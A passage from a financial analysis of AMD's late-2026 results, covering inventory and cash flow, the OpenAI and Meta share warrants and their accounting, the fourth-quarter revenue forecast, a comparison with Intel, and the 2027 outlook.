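| Investment gains, deferred tax and other items | −128 | about −600 to −1,150 |
| Cash earned before working capital | 2,499 | about 3,700 to 4,200 |
| Working capital | +456 | about −2,500 to −3,000 |
| Operating cash flow | 2,955 | 1,202 |
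| Capital spending | −389 | −648 |
| Free cash flow | 2,566 | 554 |

Working capital is mainly unsold stock and unpaid customer bills, minus what AMD owes its suppliers and others. Changes in working capital added cash in the first quarter but used $2.5 billion to $3 billion in the third. Without that, third-quarter free cash flow would have been more than $3 billion.

Inventory probably took the largest part of the cash. It rose by about $3.5 billion, from $8.045 billion at the end of March to about $11.5 billion at the end of September. If AMD added half of that in the third quarter, it used about $1.7 billion of cash.

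Unpaid customer bills probably account for much of the rest. At the end of March, customers owed AMD $6,035 million, or 59% of the quarter's revenue, which is about 54 days of sales. At the same ratio, the $1,841 million rise in revenue from the second quarter to the third would have added about $1.1 billion to unpaid bills. The two estimates total $2.8 billion, which is within the range in the table. A large delivery late in the quarter, such as the first MI455X chips, would have further raised the amount customers owed.

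Suppliers give AMD some time to pay, but less than AMD needs to make its products and collect payment from customers. An advanced accelerator takes months to make, and the customer then takes several more weeks to pay. At the end of March AMD owed suppliers $2,997 million, much less than the value of its inventory, so it had already paid for most of what it held. In the first quarter it bought $718 million of services from its joint ventures with the Chinese company Tongfu, which assemble and test chips. It owed them $556 million at the end of the quarter, or about 70 days' worth.

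A fast-growing chip company can run short of cash while its profits rise, because it keeps paying for the next quarter's larger inventory before selling it. The cash comes back when growth slows, provided the inventory sells.

Capital spending was lower than the second quarter's $808 million. Some of AMD's expansion will not count as capital spending because it is leased. As of March, AMD had signed data center and other property leases that had not yet begun, with terms of 7 to 10 years and payments totaling $4.4 billion.

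### Will the inventory sell?

AMD's inventory grew 43% between March and September, while quarterly revenue grew 30% from the first quarter to the third. AMD builds stock for future sales, so this difference does not necessarily mean it is overstocked, and inventory is better compared with the following quarter's revenue.

At the end of March, AMD had enough inventory to cover about 144 days of the second quarter's production costs. At the end of September, it had enough for about 137 days of the costs implied by its fourth-quarter forecast of $17 billion in revenue and a 55% gross margin. Measured against the costs of the quarter just ended, inventory rose from 160 days in March to 177 in September. Inventory is therefore normal only if AMD meets its forecast. If fourth-quarter sales only matched the third quarter's, AMD would have about $2.1 billion more inventory than it would at March's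 144-day ratio.

Several kinds of evidence would help to tell stock built for confirmed orders from stock that may not sell:

| Evidence | Suggests confirmed orders | Suggests stock that may not sell |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of production | More partly made chips | Finished chips piling up for several quarters |
| Product | MI450 series and Venice | Older Ryzen and Radeon chips |
| Customer payments | Deposits before delivery | Longer payment terms or late payments |
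| Fourth-quarter results | Revenue grows faster than stock | Revenue misses the forecast and stock keeps growing |
| Write-downs | None | New charges for unsold products |

AMD breaks down its inventory by stage of production but not by product. At the end of March, 59% was work in process, or partly made chips, and 32% was finished goods. Even a rise in finished goods would be ambiguous, because the chips could be accelerators waiting for a rack builder or PC processors without a buyer.

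AMD does not publish a full order book either. In March it listed $264 million of contracted future revenue, but that figure excludes ordinary chip orders. It covers only contracts expected to last more than a year, and includes development work and licensing. The clearest public evidence of a firm order is Meta's binding commitment to buy a first gigawatt of accelerators.

Write-downs are a late sign of inventory problems, and they can be reversed. AMD partly reversed its MI308 charges once it could sell some of those chips to China. Customers had wanted the chips all along, so strong demand does not guarantee that stock will sell. Construction delays could also leave accelerators in storage after a customer has ordered them.

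The most likely explanation is that AMD built most of the new stock for Helios and Venice. Both were just starting to ship, server demand exceeded supply, and AMD says it was limiting PC shipments to match sales to users. Fourth-quarter results will test this explanation. If demand fell, AMD could not quickly stop more stock arriving, because it had $25.7 billion of purchase and service commitments in March. Hsiao (2026), in *AMD's data center surge shifts growth toward AI systems*, sees AMD's next test as generating more cash and maintaining its margins.

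### The OpenAI and Meta warrants

AMD's customer warrants let OpenAI and Meta buy up to 320 million of its shares for almost nothing if they buy enough accelerators. The shares vest, meaning the customer earns them, in batches called tranches. The main terms below come from AMD's quarterly filing and its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on the Meta agreement.

| Term | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
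| Date of warrant | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| Maximum number of shares | 160 million | 160 million |
| Price per share | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Planned purchases | Up to 6 gigawatts | Up to 6 gigawatts |
| Purchase condition | Milestones for buying Instinct accelerators | First tranche after AMD ships 1 gigawatt, all shares after 6 gigawatts |
| Share price condition | Price targets and stock-performance thresholds | Thresholds that rise to $600 for the last tranche |
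| Last day to buy the shares | October 5, 2030 | February 23, 2031 |

A customer must also meet technical and commercial conditions before it can use a vested tranche, so a high share price is not enough. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* describes AMD's share price rising past Meta's final threshold, but Meta would still have to buy all 6 gigawatts to earn every share.

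No shares under Meta's and OpenAI's warrants had vested by September 26, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). The two companies would pay $3.2 million to exercise both warrants in full and would then own about 16% of AMD. At the $484 closing price on November 3, the shares would be worth about $155 billion.

Meta's warrant for 160 million AMD shares could be worth more than Meta's purchases from AMD. Meta may buy up to $60 billion of AI chips over five years, according to Alta Densidad's *AMD ofrece acciones a OpenAI y Meta para asegurar las ventas* (2026). The shares would be worth $77 billion at $484 each and $96 billion at $600.

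AMD's other shareholders would bear that cost by owning a smaller part of the company, rather than AMD paying it in cash. If both warrants vest in full, those shareholders would break even only if the deals made AMD about 20% more valuable than it would otherwise have been. That is possible, since two such large customers could bring in others, but nobody can measure what AMD would have been worth without the deals.

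### Why a higher share price produces a loss

AMD treats the warrants as a liability, like a debt it will pay in shares. When AMD's share price rises, the shares it owes become more valuable, and it records the increase as a non-cash loss. If the price falls, it records a non-cash gain.

In this example with invented figures, a customer can earn 10 million AMD shares by buying $20 billion of chips. Each share right was worth $150 when the companies signed the deal. In the first quarter of deliveries, the customer buys $2 billion of chips, a tenth of the total, so it makes progress toward 1 million shares. It buys nothing in the second quarter. AMD's share price is $480 at the end of the first quarter and $530 at the end of the second.

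| $ million | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, at contract price | 2,000 | 0 |
| Deduction for the warrant's value at signing | −150 | 0 |
| Reported revenue | 1,850 | 0 |
| Warrant liability at the end of the quarter | 480 | 530 |
| Loss from the change in the warrant's value | 330 | 50 |

US accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a discount on its purchases, so the seller deducts the discount from revenue. The seller fixes the discount at the warrant's value on the day it was granted. Later changes in that value are recorded elsewhere in the income statement and do not affect revenue. The example leaves out the chance that the customer never earns the shares. Including it would lower the warrant's value.

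AMD confirmed in its first-quarter filing that it would account for the warrants as a liability until they met certain conditions for treatment as equity. The warrants had no effect on its accounts at that point. AMD does not explain the deduction from revenue in the warrant note, and the amount it deducted in the third quarter is unclear.

The deduction lowers AMD's adjusted results as well as its GAAP ones. AMD excludes the $1,097 million loss from its non-GAAP profit but uses the same revenue figure for GAAP and non-GAAP results. A deduction also reduces gross margin. If the chips in the example cost $900 million to make, the warrant would lower the margin on them from 55% to about 51%. Warrants may therefore be one reason AMD expects a slightly lower gross margin as Helios sales grow.

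The third-quarter loss of $1,097 million was small for warrants covering 320 million shares. It comes to only $3.43 a share, much less than AMD's share price can move in a day. AMD had probably recorded a liability for only the small part of the warrants linked to its first deliveries. If the value per share had risen by $300 since signing, for instance, the loss would correspond to fewer than 4 million shares.

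Hu told analysts to expect larger charges as deliveries grow, according to Colliander (2026) in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*. A charge caused by a rising share price reflects the fact that the shares AMD promised its customers are worth more than when it made the promise. It is not a sign that the chip business is doing badly.

### AMD's investments in customers and partners

AMD is also putting money into companies that buy or promote its products.

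| Company | AMD's commitment | Business with AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | Plans to install up to 2 gigawatts of MI450-series accelerators |
| Meta | $1 billion | Plans to install up to 6 gigawatts of accelerators, and buys server processors |
| Nutanix | $250 million | Sells software that companies use to run their data centers |

AMD announced the Anthropic investment together with the accelerator deal in July (Lilly, 2026, *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal*). The Meta investment came on October 28, when Meta was selling new shares. Nvidia had already agreed to put in $3 billion (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*).

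Unlike a warrant, an investment gives AMD something in return. If AMD buys $1 billion of Meta shares at the market price, it gets shares worth $1 billion that it can later sell. A stake in a private company is harder to value and sell. AMD's holdings of untraded shares and similar investments grew from $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

In March AMD was guaranteeing data center leases for some of its commercial partners, with a maximum exposure of $4.1 billion and terms of up to 15 years. AMD may have to pay if a partner defaults, and it sometimes receives warrants for taking that risk. It has also signed multi-year agreements to rent computing capacity from cloud companies, some of which may also be its customers. AMD can use that capacity itself or pass it on to others.

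Free cash flow excludes purchases of stakes in other companies, which accountants classify as investing, but includes customers' payments for chips. If AMD invested $1 billion in a customer that spent it all on AMD chips, AMD's free cash flow would rise by $1 billion while its bank balance stayed the same, before counting the cost of making the chips. Investors worried about such circular deals should therefore also look at AMD's investing cash flows.

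### Is AMD paying for its own demand?

Critics argue that AI companies are propping up one another's sales by acting as customers, suppliers and investors at the same time. In AMD's case, AMD gives a customer shares or cash, the customer places an order, and the order makes AMD's shares more valuable. Investors may then mistake demand that AMD bought with its own shares for demand that would exist anyway.

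Other chip companies have made similar deals. Colliander notes that Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and that Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares. Because such deals are common, AMD's deals look less like a sign of weakness, but trouble at one large AI company could also spread to several suppliers.

The main reply is that the customers have other sources of money and use the chips. Meta has a large advertising business, and OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money from many other investors. All three are running models on their first Helios racks. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research told Reuters that the incentives had probably helped with some sales, but that customers' need for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more.

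The size of AMD's investments partly supports both sides. The three commitments total $6.25 billion, equal to 73% of Data Center revenue in the third quarter and 24% of the segment's $26.4 billion in revenue over the last four quarters. That is large enough to matter, but even if customers had spent every dollar on AMD orders, they would have needed other funds for about three-quarters of what they bought from the segment over those four quarters.

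The share of a customer's purchases that AMD's investment would cover varies widely. Meta plans to spend up to $60 billion on 6 gigawatts, or $10 billion per gigawatt. AMD's $1 billion investment equals a tenth of the cost of the first gigawatt and less than 2% of the full amount. At the same price, Anthropic's 2 gigawatts would cost $20 billion, and AMD's $5 billion would cover a quarter of that. If Anthropic instead paid the reported price of complete Helios racks, it would spend at least twice as much, and AMD's money would cover no more than about an eighth.

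Circular financing, in which AMD funds customers that then buy its chips, is unlikely to explain the third-quarter results. AMD announced the Meta investment a month after the quarter ended. None of the warrants had vested, so neither OpenAI nor Meta could have sold AMD shares to pay for chips. The Anthropic deal fell within the quarter, but Anthropic had only begun to install its racks, and most accelerator revenue probably came from the older MI350 series.

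More than half of Data Center revenue came from server processors, which do not count toward the warrants. Among accelerator customers, Microsoft has installed Helios racks but is not among AMD's announced warrant holders or investments. Oracle's case is less clear because purchases through approved third parties can count toward OpenAI's warrant. A cloud company that buys AMD accelerators for OpenAI's use could therefore help OpenAI earn shares.

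The objection becomes stronger once the warrants start to vest. If Meta earned a sixth of its shares for each gigawatt, though the actual tranches may differ, the first batch would be about 26.7 million shares, worth $12.9 billion at $484 each. The gigawatt of chips would cost roughly $10 billion, so Meta could sell the shares, within some limits, and recover more than it had spent. That would give even a customer with little need for the chips a reason to take delivery.

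The size of the original agreements will be weaker evidence of demand than whether customers keep their accelerators busy and order more after they have earned their shares. AMD expects to give more detail in 2027 on when the new shares will begin to dilute other shareholders.

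## Which businesses drive the $17 billion forecast

AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%. AI accelerators account for most of the expected growth. AMD expects its Data Center segment to add more revenue than the company as a whole, which implies that combined revenue from its other businesses will fall.

The table compares the forecast with the third-quarter results. The guidance comes from 凤凰网. LSEG compiled the consensus, which Reuters reported in *AMD forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates as data-center growth accelerates* (2026).

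| Measure | Third-quarter result | Fourth-quarter forecast | Consensus for the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.38 billion | about $17.0 billion | $16.23 billion |
| Growth on the year | 45% | about 66% | 58% |
| Growth on the quarter | 16% | about 27% | 21% |
| Non-GAAP gross margin | 56% | about 55% | 55.27% |
| Non-GAAP operating expenses | about $3.55 billion (derived) | about $3.75 billion | – |

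The $17 billion midpoint of AMD's revenue forecast was 4.7% above LSEG's consensus. Bloomberg's average of analysts' estimates was slightly higher than LSEG's, at $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Forecasts $17 Billion Quarter as Data-Center Growth Counters PC Slump* (2026). The bottom of AMD's range was also above both averages. Only the gross margin forecast fell short, by about a quarter of a percentage point.

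AMD also widened its forecast range to $510 million on either side of the midpoint, from $300 million, or 2.3%, in August. It beat the midpoint by about 3% in each of the last two quarters, but a similar beat this time would only bring it to the top of the range, at $17.5 billion.

### How much comes from Data Center

Hu said on the November call that Data Center revenue would rise by about 50% from the third quarter, according to the AI-assisted Chinese transcript in 网易's *AMD电话会* (2026). That would bring it to about $12.8 billion, which is three-quarters of AMD's forecast revenue and 138% more than a year earlier.

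| $ million | Third quarter | Fourth quarter (implied) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 8,546 | about 12,820 | +4,270 |
| Client and Gaming, and Embedded | 4,831 | about 4,180 | −650 |
| Total | 13,377 | about 17,000 | +3,620 |

On these figures, Data Center contributes 118% of the increase in AMD's revenue, and the other two segments' combined revenue falls about 13%. The 13% is much less certain than the 118%, because a small error in Data Center's growth rate changes it a lot. The decline would be only about 5% if Data Center grew 45%, and 22% if it grew 55%. Assuming total revenue reaches the forecast's midpoint, the other segments' combined revenue would fall if Data Center grew more than about 42%.

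Hu's figure is consistent with Su's outlook for the full year. Su expects Data Center revenue in 2026 to be more than double that of 2025, 东方财富网 reported. The segment brought in about $16.6 billion in 2025 and $21.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it needs at least $12.2 billion in the fourth quarter. Hu's 50% growth would exceed that minimum by about $600 million, while an estimate of $12 billion, or growth of about 40%, would fall slightly short.

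Even the minimum of $12.2 billion would account for the whole increase in AMD's revenue, so both executives' statements lead to the same conclusion. However, only Hu's implies that revenue from the rest of the company would clearly fall.

Client and Gaming is the likelier source of that fall. Embedded's growth has been speeding up, and even if its revenue stayed at $1,109 million, Client and Gaming revenue would drop to about $3.07 billion, 17% less than in the third quarter. Kovar reported that Su expects PC sales in the second half to be weaker than usual for the season because memory prices are holding back demand. Gaming revenue could also fall, since console makers normally buy most of their holiday chips before the fourth quarter.

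Revenue from AMD's Radeon AI PRO graphics cards, which developers use to run and adjust AI models on their own computers, rose significantly from the second quarter to the third, and AMD expects strong growth to continue. AMD reports these cards as part of its $773 million gaming chip business, so they cannot offset much of a decline in PC processors.

### Accelerators and server processors

Hu also said data center AI revenue would exceed server processor revenue for the first time in the fourth quarter, so accelerators must supply at least half of Data Center's growth.

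If we count only servers and accelerators in the segment, accelerators brought in at most half of its third-quarter revenue, or $4,273 million, because servers were the larger business. In the fourth quarter, accelerators must bring in more than half of about $12,820 million, or more than about $6,410 million. Their revenue must therefore rise by at least $2,137 million, half of the segment's $4,273 million increase. Accelerators would account for at least half of the increase at any segment total, so this result does not depend on Hu's 50% being exact.

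Accelerators' share is probably well above half. It would be exactly half only if the accelerator and server businesses were the same size in both quarters, but Hu described a very significant step up in data center AI compared with servers. The table shows accelerator revenue under different assumptions.

| Assumed server revenue, third quarter | Accelerator revenue, third quarter | Accelerator revenue, fourth quarter, if servers grow 10% | If servers grow 20% |
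|---|---|---|---|
| $4.4 billion | $4.1 billion | $8.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $5.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $7.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| $5.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $6.8 billion | $6.2 billion (servers still larger) |

Hu's statement rules out the last case, in which servers would bring in $6.6 billion. In the other five cases, accelerators account for 77% to 90% of the segment's growth, and their revenue rises by 82% to 122% in a single quarter. Growth of 10% to 20% in server processors would still add $440 million to $1 billion, more than the Embedded segment and the Client and Gaming segment combined have added in any recent quarter.

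Hu's figure for the segment also implies that third-quarter accelerator revenue was at least $2.6 billion, if server revenue grows by $500 million in the fourth quarter. The earlier minimum was $3.0 billion, which assumed that revenue outside Data Center would stay level.

Helios should account for most of the increase in accelerator revenue, since Su expects deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter. Accelerators add $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion in the five possible cases. At the reported price of $5 million to $5.5 million for a complete rack, that revenue would equal 600 to 760 racks, which would draw about 0.14 to 0.19 gigawatts. At the roughly $10 billion per gigawatt implied by Meta's agreement, it would equal 0.33 to 0.38 gigawatts.

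AMD can therefore reach its forecast while delivering well under half a gigawatt of new equipment, a small part of the agreements it has signed. This makes the forecast more believable, but it also means AMD could fall below its range if a few hundred racks were delivered a month late. If AMD received the full price, a delay to 100 racks would move about $500 million of revenue into 2027, roughly the difference between the midpoint and the bottom of the range.

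### What the forecast implies for profit

AMD's other figures imply non-GAAP operating income of about $5.6 billion, though the company did not forecast it. A 55% gross margin on $17 billion of revenue gives $9.35 billion of gross profit, and subtracting $3.75 billion of operating expenses leaves $5.6 billion.

| Non-GAAP, $ million | Third quarter | Fourth quarter (implied) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
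| Revenue | 13,377 | 17,000 | +27% |
| Gross profit | about 7,475 | 9,350 | +25% |
| Operating expenses | about 3,550 | 3,750 | +6% |
| Operating income | 3,923 | 5,600 | +43% |
| Operating margin | 29% | 33% | +4 points |

Operating income would be nearly double the $2.9 billion AMD reported for the fourth quarter of 2025. At the third quarter's tax rate and share count, it would produce adjusted earnings of a little under $3 per share, compared with $2.09.

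Revenue at the bottom of the forecast range would reduce gross profit by about $280 million, and a gross margin one percentage point below the forecast would reduce it by $170 million. Together, the revenue range and the rounding in the margin forecast imply operating income of $5.2 billion to $6.0 billion.

The operating margin would rise even though the gross margin would fall. AMD would keep about 52 cents of gross profit from each additional dollar of revenue, less than its 56-cent average, but would spend only about 6 cents of it on additional research, marketing and administration. That would leave 46 cents of operating income, compared with an average of 29 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter.

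That 52% understates how much the revenue mix will change, because the forecast combines new Data Center sales with lost sales elsewhere. If the $650 million of lost revenue had a gross margin of 45%, AMD would lose about $290 million of gross profit on it. The new Data Center revenue would then have to add about $2,170 million of gross profit for the total to reach $9,350 million, a margin of about 51% on the segment's $4,273 million of growth.

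Helios probably has a gross margin somewhat below that. For example, if $500 million of the growth came from server processors with a 60% margin, the accelerators' margin would be a little under 50%. Both margins are assumptions. A margin near 50% is low for AMD but still fits a business that sells mainly its own chips.

Racks could therefore hold down AMD's gross margin for several quarters while raising its profit. The forecast does not show what margin Helios will earn once production is running smoothly.

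### AMD and Intel

If AMD reaches its forecast, it will have more revenue than Intel in a quarter for the first time. Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time* made this comparison the day after AMD reported. Intel expects between $15 billion and $16 billion, so the top of its range is $490 million below the bottom of AMD's. If AMD came in at the bottom of its range, Intel would have to beat the top of its own by more than 3% to stay ahead.

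Intel's forecast was well below analysts' estimates and set off a worldwide fall in chip shares. Intel's own shares dropped the most in decades, Dina reported. The PC slowdown hurts Intel more than AMD because PC processors make up a larger share of Intel's business.

Demand for server chips is strong, but Intel hasn't been able to make enough of them to easily offset weak PC sales. It makes many of its processors itself, so it can't just order more from an outside supplier when demand changes. Moving factory capacity from PC chips to server chips takes time, and some production lines can't make both. AMD has supply problems too, but Intel sells very little of the kind of product that is growing fastest at AMD.

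Accelerators account for AMD's revenue lead over Intel. In the cases above, they should bring in $6.4 billion to $8.0 billion in the fourth quarter, which leaves $9.0 billion to $10.6 billion for everything else AMD sells. Intel's total revenue would be at least about 1.5 times that remainder. AMD has gained share from Intel in server processors, but Intel still ships nearly two-thirds of x86 server chips and sells far more PC processors.

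Total revenue also doesn't account for costs. Some of AMD's revenue goes directly to the suppliers of the memory in its accelerators, while Intel has to pay for factories, which AMD does not own. AMD's third-quarter GAAP gross margin was 54% and Intel's was 43%, so AMD probably passed Intel in profit before it caught up in sales.

TechRadar's *AMD says it will outsell Intel for the first time* described AMD as set to become the larger company by revenue, which is accurate for one quarter. For the full year, AMD's three reported quarters and its forecast add up to about $52 billion, and Intel needs to average only $13 billion a quarter to match that.

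### Parts, power and buildings

Su acknowledged on the call that customers want more than AMD can supply. She said AMD was working with its suppliers to increase production of five kinds of parts:

- wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes the chips
- substrates, the boards inside a chip package that connect it to the rest of the system
- advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS
- memory, above all the high-bandwidth kind
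- other components

AMD can finish only as many Helios racks as its scarcest part allows. Each rack needs 864 stacks of HBM4 memory and 576 compute chips. If AMD had enough compute chips for 700 racks but memory for only 600, it could finish 600, and the chips it had already bought for the other 100 would stay in inventory.

AMD had much of what it needed for the fourth quarter before the quarter began. Its forecast implies production costs of about $7.65 billion, and it held $11.5 billion of inventory at the end of September. Some of that inventory was PC chips and parts for later quarters, but accelerators take months to make, so most of those due for delivery by December must have been in production before October.

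钛媒体's *AMD的CPU时代，正在「落幕」*, a November 8 opinion column, puts the third-quarter rise in inventory at about $3 billion, well above the $1.7 billion implied by steady growth since March. An increase that large would account for all or nearly all of the cash that working capital absorbed, and it suggests AMD built up stock quickly just before the Helios launch. The remaining risks for the fourth quarter are mainly in packaging, assembly and delivery.

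Supply matters more for 2027. AMD must order much of TSMC's scarce packaging and 3-nanometer capacity long before it knows exactly how many accelerators customers can install.

Rising prices are a separate problem from shortages. Hu said AMD had signed long-term agreements with some suppliers and customers, and was discussing with customers how to share the higher cost of memory and other parts, 钛媒体 reported. If AMD passed on the extra cost without adding a profit, its gross margin would fall. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $45 to make. If memory adds $5 to the cost and AMD raises the price by $5, gross profit stays at $55, but gross margin drops from 55% to 52.4%.

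Customers also need sites, power and money. Su said AMD had planned the roughly 3 gigawatts for 2027 jointly with them, which reduces the common risk that accelerators arrive before the data center is ready. Joint planning gives less assurance about financing. AMD can check whether a building has a power connection, but it has less control over whether a customer can still borrow in a year, and some customers depend on continued fundraising.

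Delays in power and buildings are less of a risk to the fourth-quarter forecast. A few hundred megawatts spread across several very large customers is little by their standards. If AMD books sales when rack builders take the chips, a late building would affect those sales only if the customer postponed its next order.

### The outlook for 2027

AMD expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, and Data Center to supply more than 80% of it. Su said that rate was more than double the one in the long-term plan AMD gave investors in November 2025, according to 网易.

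She also raised two forecasts from August. AMD now expects server processor revenue to double in 2027, instead of growing by more than 70% as it forecast then, and data center AI revenue to grow faster than it had predicted. She said that customers had expanded their plans for both EPYC and Instinct and that AMD had secured more supply.

EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026) and 东方财富网 put Data Center's share at more than 80%, while 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑*, puts it at about 80%. Su's prepared remarks support the higher figure.

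The table converts the percentages into dollars, using the minimum of 80% for both growth and Data Center's share. Revenue for 2026 is the total of the three reported quarters and the fourth-quarter forecast.

| $ billion | 2026 | 2027 at the minimum | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | about 52.2 | 93.9 | 80% |
| Data Center | about 33.9 | 75.1 | 122% |
| Other segments | about 18.3 | 18.8 | 3% |

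AMD's other segments could do worse than that and the outlook would still be achievable. If they continued at the rate implied for the fourth quarter, they would bring in about $16.7 billion in 2027, a decline of 9%. Data Center would then need to bring in $77 billion, or 82% of the total, which is still consistent with AMD's statements. Su said AMD would concentrate on business PCs, expensive consumer models and desktop processors in the shrinking PC market. She expects the most volatility in the cheapest PCs, where she said AMD has the least at stake.

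AMD could grow 80% in a year with slower quarter-to-quarter growth than it expects now. If revenue reaches $17 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, increases of about 13% a quarter would be enough, bringing revenue to about $28 billion in the last quarter of 2027. AMD grew 16% in the third quarter of 2026 and forecasts 27% for the fourth. A shortfall at the end of 2026 would make the target much harder to reach, because every later quarter would start from a lower level.

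If server processors bring in $15 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and double in 2027, accelerator revenue would need to grow faster, to about two and a half times its 2026 level, or roughly $37 billion to $45 billion. Spread over 3 gigawatts, that is $12 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, which is above the price implied by Meta's agreement but below the price of complete Helios racks. The revenue outlook and the planned deployments are therefore broadly consistent.

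Deploying three gigawatts in a year is a bigger task than the percentages suggest. It averages 0.75 gigawatts a quarter, about two to five times the new accelerator capacity implied for the fourth quarter of 2026. Some of the 2027 accelerators will go elsewhere, for example to LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer due to start in the second half of the year with AMD's MI430X chips. AMD is also discussing deployments of several gigawatts of its next-generation MI500 chips with leading AI developers.

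Hu expects operating expenses to grow less than half as fast as revenue in 2027. If those expenses take up 26% of revenue in 2026, and revenue then grows 80% while expenses grow 40%, their share would fall to about 20%. AMD could then raise its operating margin even if racks and memory costs cut its gross margin by several points. This explains why Su could promise that earnings would grow faster than revenue.

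These are weaker commitments than the quarterly forecast. AMD has a good record with three-month guidance, which mostly covers products already being made. The 2027 outlook depends on unfinished buildings and on chips that TSMC has yet to produce. Su based it on customers' plans and did not say how much of the expected revenue came from firm orders.

### How investors and analysts reacted

AMD's shares rose more than 9% in after-hours trading following the results, then gave back part of the gain, according to 金融界's *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026). 박 put the rise at about 8%. At its peak, the rise from the $484 close added roughly $70 billion to AMD's market value. After-hours prices are a less reliable measure of investor opinion than those of a full trading day because fewer investors are trading.

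AMD's shares had fallen after the August report, even though that forecast also beat consensus, by 3.8%. November's forecast beat it by only slightly more, 4.7%, and the margin forecast was worse. The bigger changes were in investors' expectations for AMD, which Intel's results had raised before the August report but lowered before November's, and in AMD's outlook for 2027, which the company raised in November.

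The report relieved investors, who already valued AMD very highly. The company's market value had briefly passed $1 trillion before the results came out. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, thought the results would encourage investors who had become stricter about AI spending and its returns.

钛媒体's columnist was more doubtful, and called the 80% growth rate, which AMD presented as a minimum, an optimistic bet that marks the upper limit of what AMD might achieve. The columnist is right that it depends on many things going well together, but the fourth-quarter forecast makes 80% look less extreme, because AMD would still reach it if growth slowed by half from one quarter to the next.

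The column's concern about customers is harder to answer because OpenAI and Meta, two of the first users of Helios, are also developing their own AI chips. If those chips work well, the two companies could buy fewer accelerators from AMD after their first deployments. AMD could still sell them host processors, but these bring in much less money than the accelerators they control.

Custom chips are unlikely to replace many AMD accelerators before the end of 2026. They take years to design and produce in large numbers, and companies short of computing power have reason to use every supplier they can. The risk of replacement grows from 2027, when AMD expects a few very large customers to take several gigawatts of equipment. Each of those customers will also have more alternatives by then.

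The columnist also questioned whether AMD could keep its gross margin near 55% in 2027 as accelerators make up more of its sales. The implied gross margin on new Data Center revenue is about 51%. If that continued, adding $41 billion of this revenue in 2027 would lower AMD's average to roughly 53%. Better production yields or a larger contribution from servers could prevent that, and Hu's expense plan leaves room for the operating margin to rise either way.

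AMD had two investor conferences scheduled after the November call, one on December 1 and Barclays' technology conference on December 9, but the fourth-quarter accounts will provide firmer evidence than either. Data Center revenue near $12.8 billion with a 55% gross margin would confirm that AMD can deliver racks in large numbers at roughly the profit it expects. If AMD reached $17 billion with much less from Data Center, that would mean PC and gaming sales had held up better than planned and Helios was behind schedule.
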